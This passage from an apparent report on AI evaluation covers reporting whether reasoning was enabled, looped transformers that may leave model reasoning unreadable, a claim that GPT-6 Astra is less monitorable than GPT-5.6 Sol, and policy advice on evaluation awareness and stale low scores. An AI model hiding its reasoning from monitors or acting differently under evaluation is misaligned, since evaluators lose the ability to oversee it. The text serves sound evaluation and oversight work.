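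Readers often can't tell which comparison a study made. Of the papers on reasoning models that *Frontier Lag* examined in full, only 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was on or off. An evaluator should report this setting, along with the exact model version, the date, the tools and whether the model could keep its reasoning between turns. If the model's reasoning can't be switched off, the experiment has no true no-reasoning condition.

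Changes in model design could also make old limits on unwritten reasoning obsolete. Fortune (2026) reports that experts are concerned about OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. These networks pass text through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token, which allows more sequential steps between one readable word and the next. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

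Readable reasoning also lets evaluators see how a model arrived at its score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable, give independent evaluators standard access, and strengthen safeguards after deployment, so that less depends on tests before release.

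Low scores go out of date sooner than high ones because a newer model may have gained an ability the old one lacked. If an old model succeeded unaided, newer and more capable models probably can too, unless their training makes them refuse. When a new model comes out, an evaluator with little time can start with the condition that gives the most help. If the model tries and fails, the earlier conclusion probably stands. If it succeeds, the evaluator needs to repeat the unaided test, because the old score no longer shows whether the model depends on the help.
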